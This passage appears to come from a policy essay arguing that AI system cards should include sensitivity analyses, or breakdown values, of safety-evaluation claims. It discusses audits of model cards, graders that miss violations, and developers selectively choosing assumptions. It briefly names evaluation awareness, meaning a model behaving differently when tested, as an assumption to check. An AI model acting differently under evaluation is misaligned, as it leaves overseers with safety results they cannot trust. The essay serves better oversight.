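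All three auditors helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies for comment and believe reporting has become more detailed over time. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a broader but shallower review, examined 100 model cards. More than 90% of the cards included technical categories of information, but often fewer than half included a given safety-critical category.

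These audits do not show whether recent system cards contain any formal sensitivity analysis. STREAM has no criterion for it, so Reed and colleagues did not score it. The cards do contain some of the information needed for one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' disclosures, lists rule-in and rule-out thresholds and human baselines among the published details of Anthropic's biology tests. An outsider can calculate a breakdown value from a threshold and a score. Other cards give warnings without numbers. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* cautions that error rates on its hardest safety tests do not represent average traffic, because OpenAI built the tests from cases its models handled badly. This identifies an assumption and suggests the direction of the error, but a sensitivity analysis would also report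 how much real traffic would have to differ from the tests to change the conclusion.

### Objections

Safety teams often work under severe time pressure, and McCaslin and colleagues cite releases where staff had only hours or days to interpret results. Most of the extra work in a sensitivity analysis is gathering evidence about the parameters; the calculations in the example take minutes once the counts exist. Xiang and colleagues found that language models with structured prompts can help suggest possible confounders. Breakdown values also help teams decide which evidence to gather. In the example, 34 of the 50 lost runs without logs would have to contain violations to overturn the claim, so the company can leave those runs alone and spend its time on the grader. The analysis may still delay a release if the result is fragile, but that is a good reason for a delay.

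A more serious problem is that developers can choose which assumptions to examine. A company could report a reassuring breakdown value for lost runs and leave out evaluation awareness, or choose a narrow range for λ after seeing that a λ of 2.2 would overturn its claim. Fixing the list of assumptions in advance helps only if someone outside the company has a say in it. An independent evaluator or government institute could choose the assumptions and ranges, and the report could print both sides' ranges where they disagree. As another safeguard, the evaluator could publish separately. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes its own assessment beside the company's where public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also issues corrections when it finds errors.

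Completing the template could also become a substitute for good evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for collecting evaluation records, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous evaluation. Similarly, a fully completed template can rest on planted violations that were far too easy to catch, so reviewers need to examine the evidence column before the numbers.

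Numbers such as 2.2 can also give a false impression of precision. Developers should state that a breakdown value is not an estimate of λ, round it and show the formula. Costa considers it a shortcoming that sensitivity analysis "remains largely descriptive rather than inferential" and prefers to report a probability. People who disagree about the probability can still agree on the breakdown value, so the breakdown value is usually the better main result for a safety report. A developer who reports a probability should put the breakdown value beside it, along with the probability under at least one less favourable prior.

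Some details could help an attacker if published, such as the violations a grader misses or the prompts that drew out a model's best performance in biology. These can go into a confidential annex. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold sensitive information if they share it with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, whose statement then appears in the public report. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends publishing one example test question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed.

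The breakdown value seldom needs to be secret. Telling readers that a claim fails if the grader catches fewer than 68% of violations doesn't reveal which violations it misses. The evidence that the grader catches more than 68% may have to stay in the annex, and the public then has to trust whoever read it. The institute should therefore state which parameters it checked, what ranges it found plausible and whether it agrees with the decision. If it says only that it "reviewed the evaluation", readers can't tell whether anyone examined the assumption most likely to fail.
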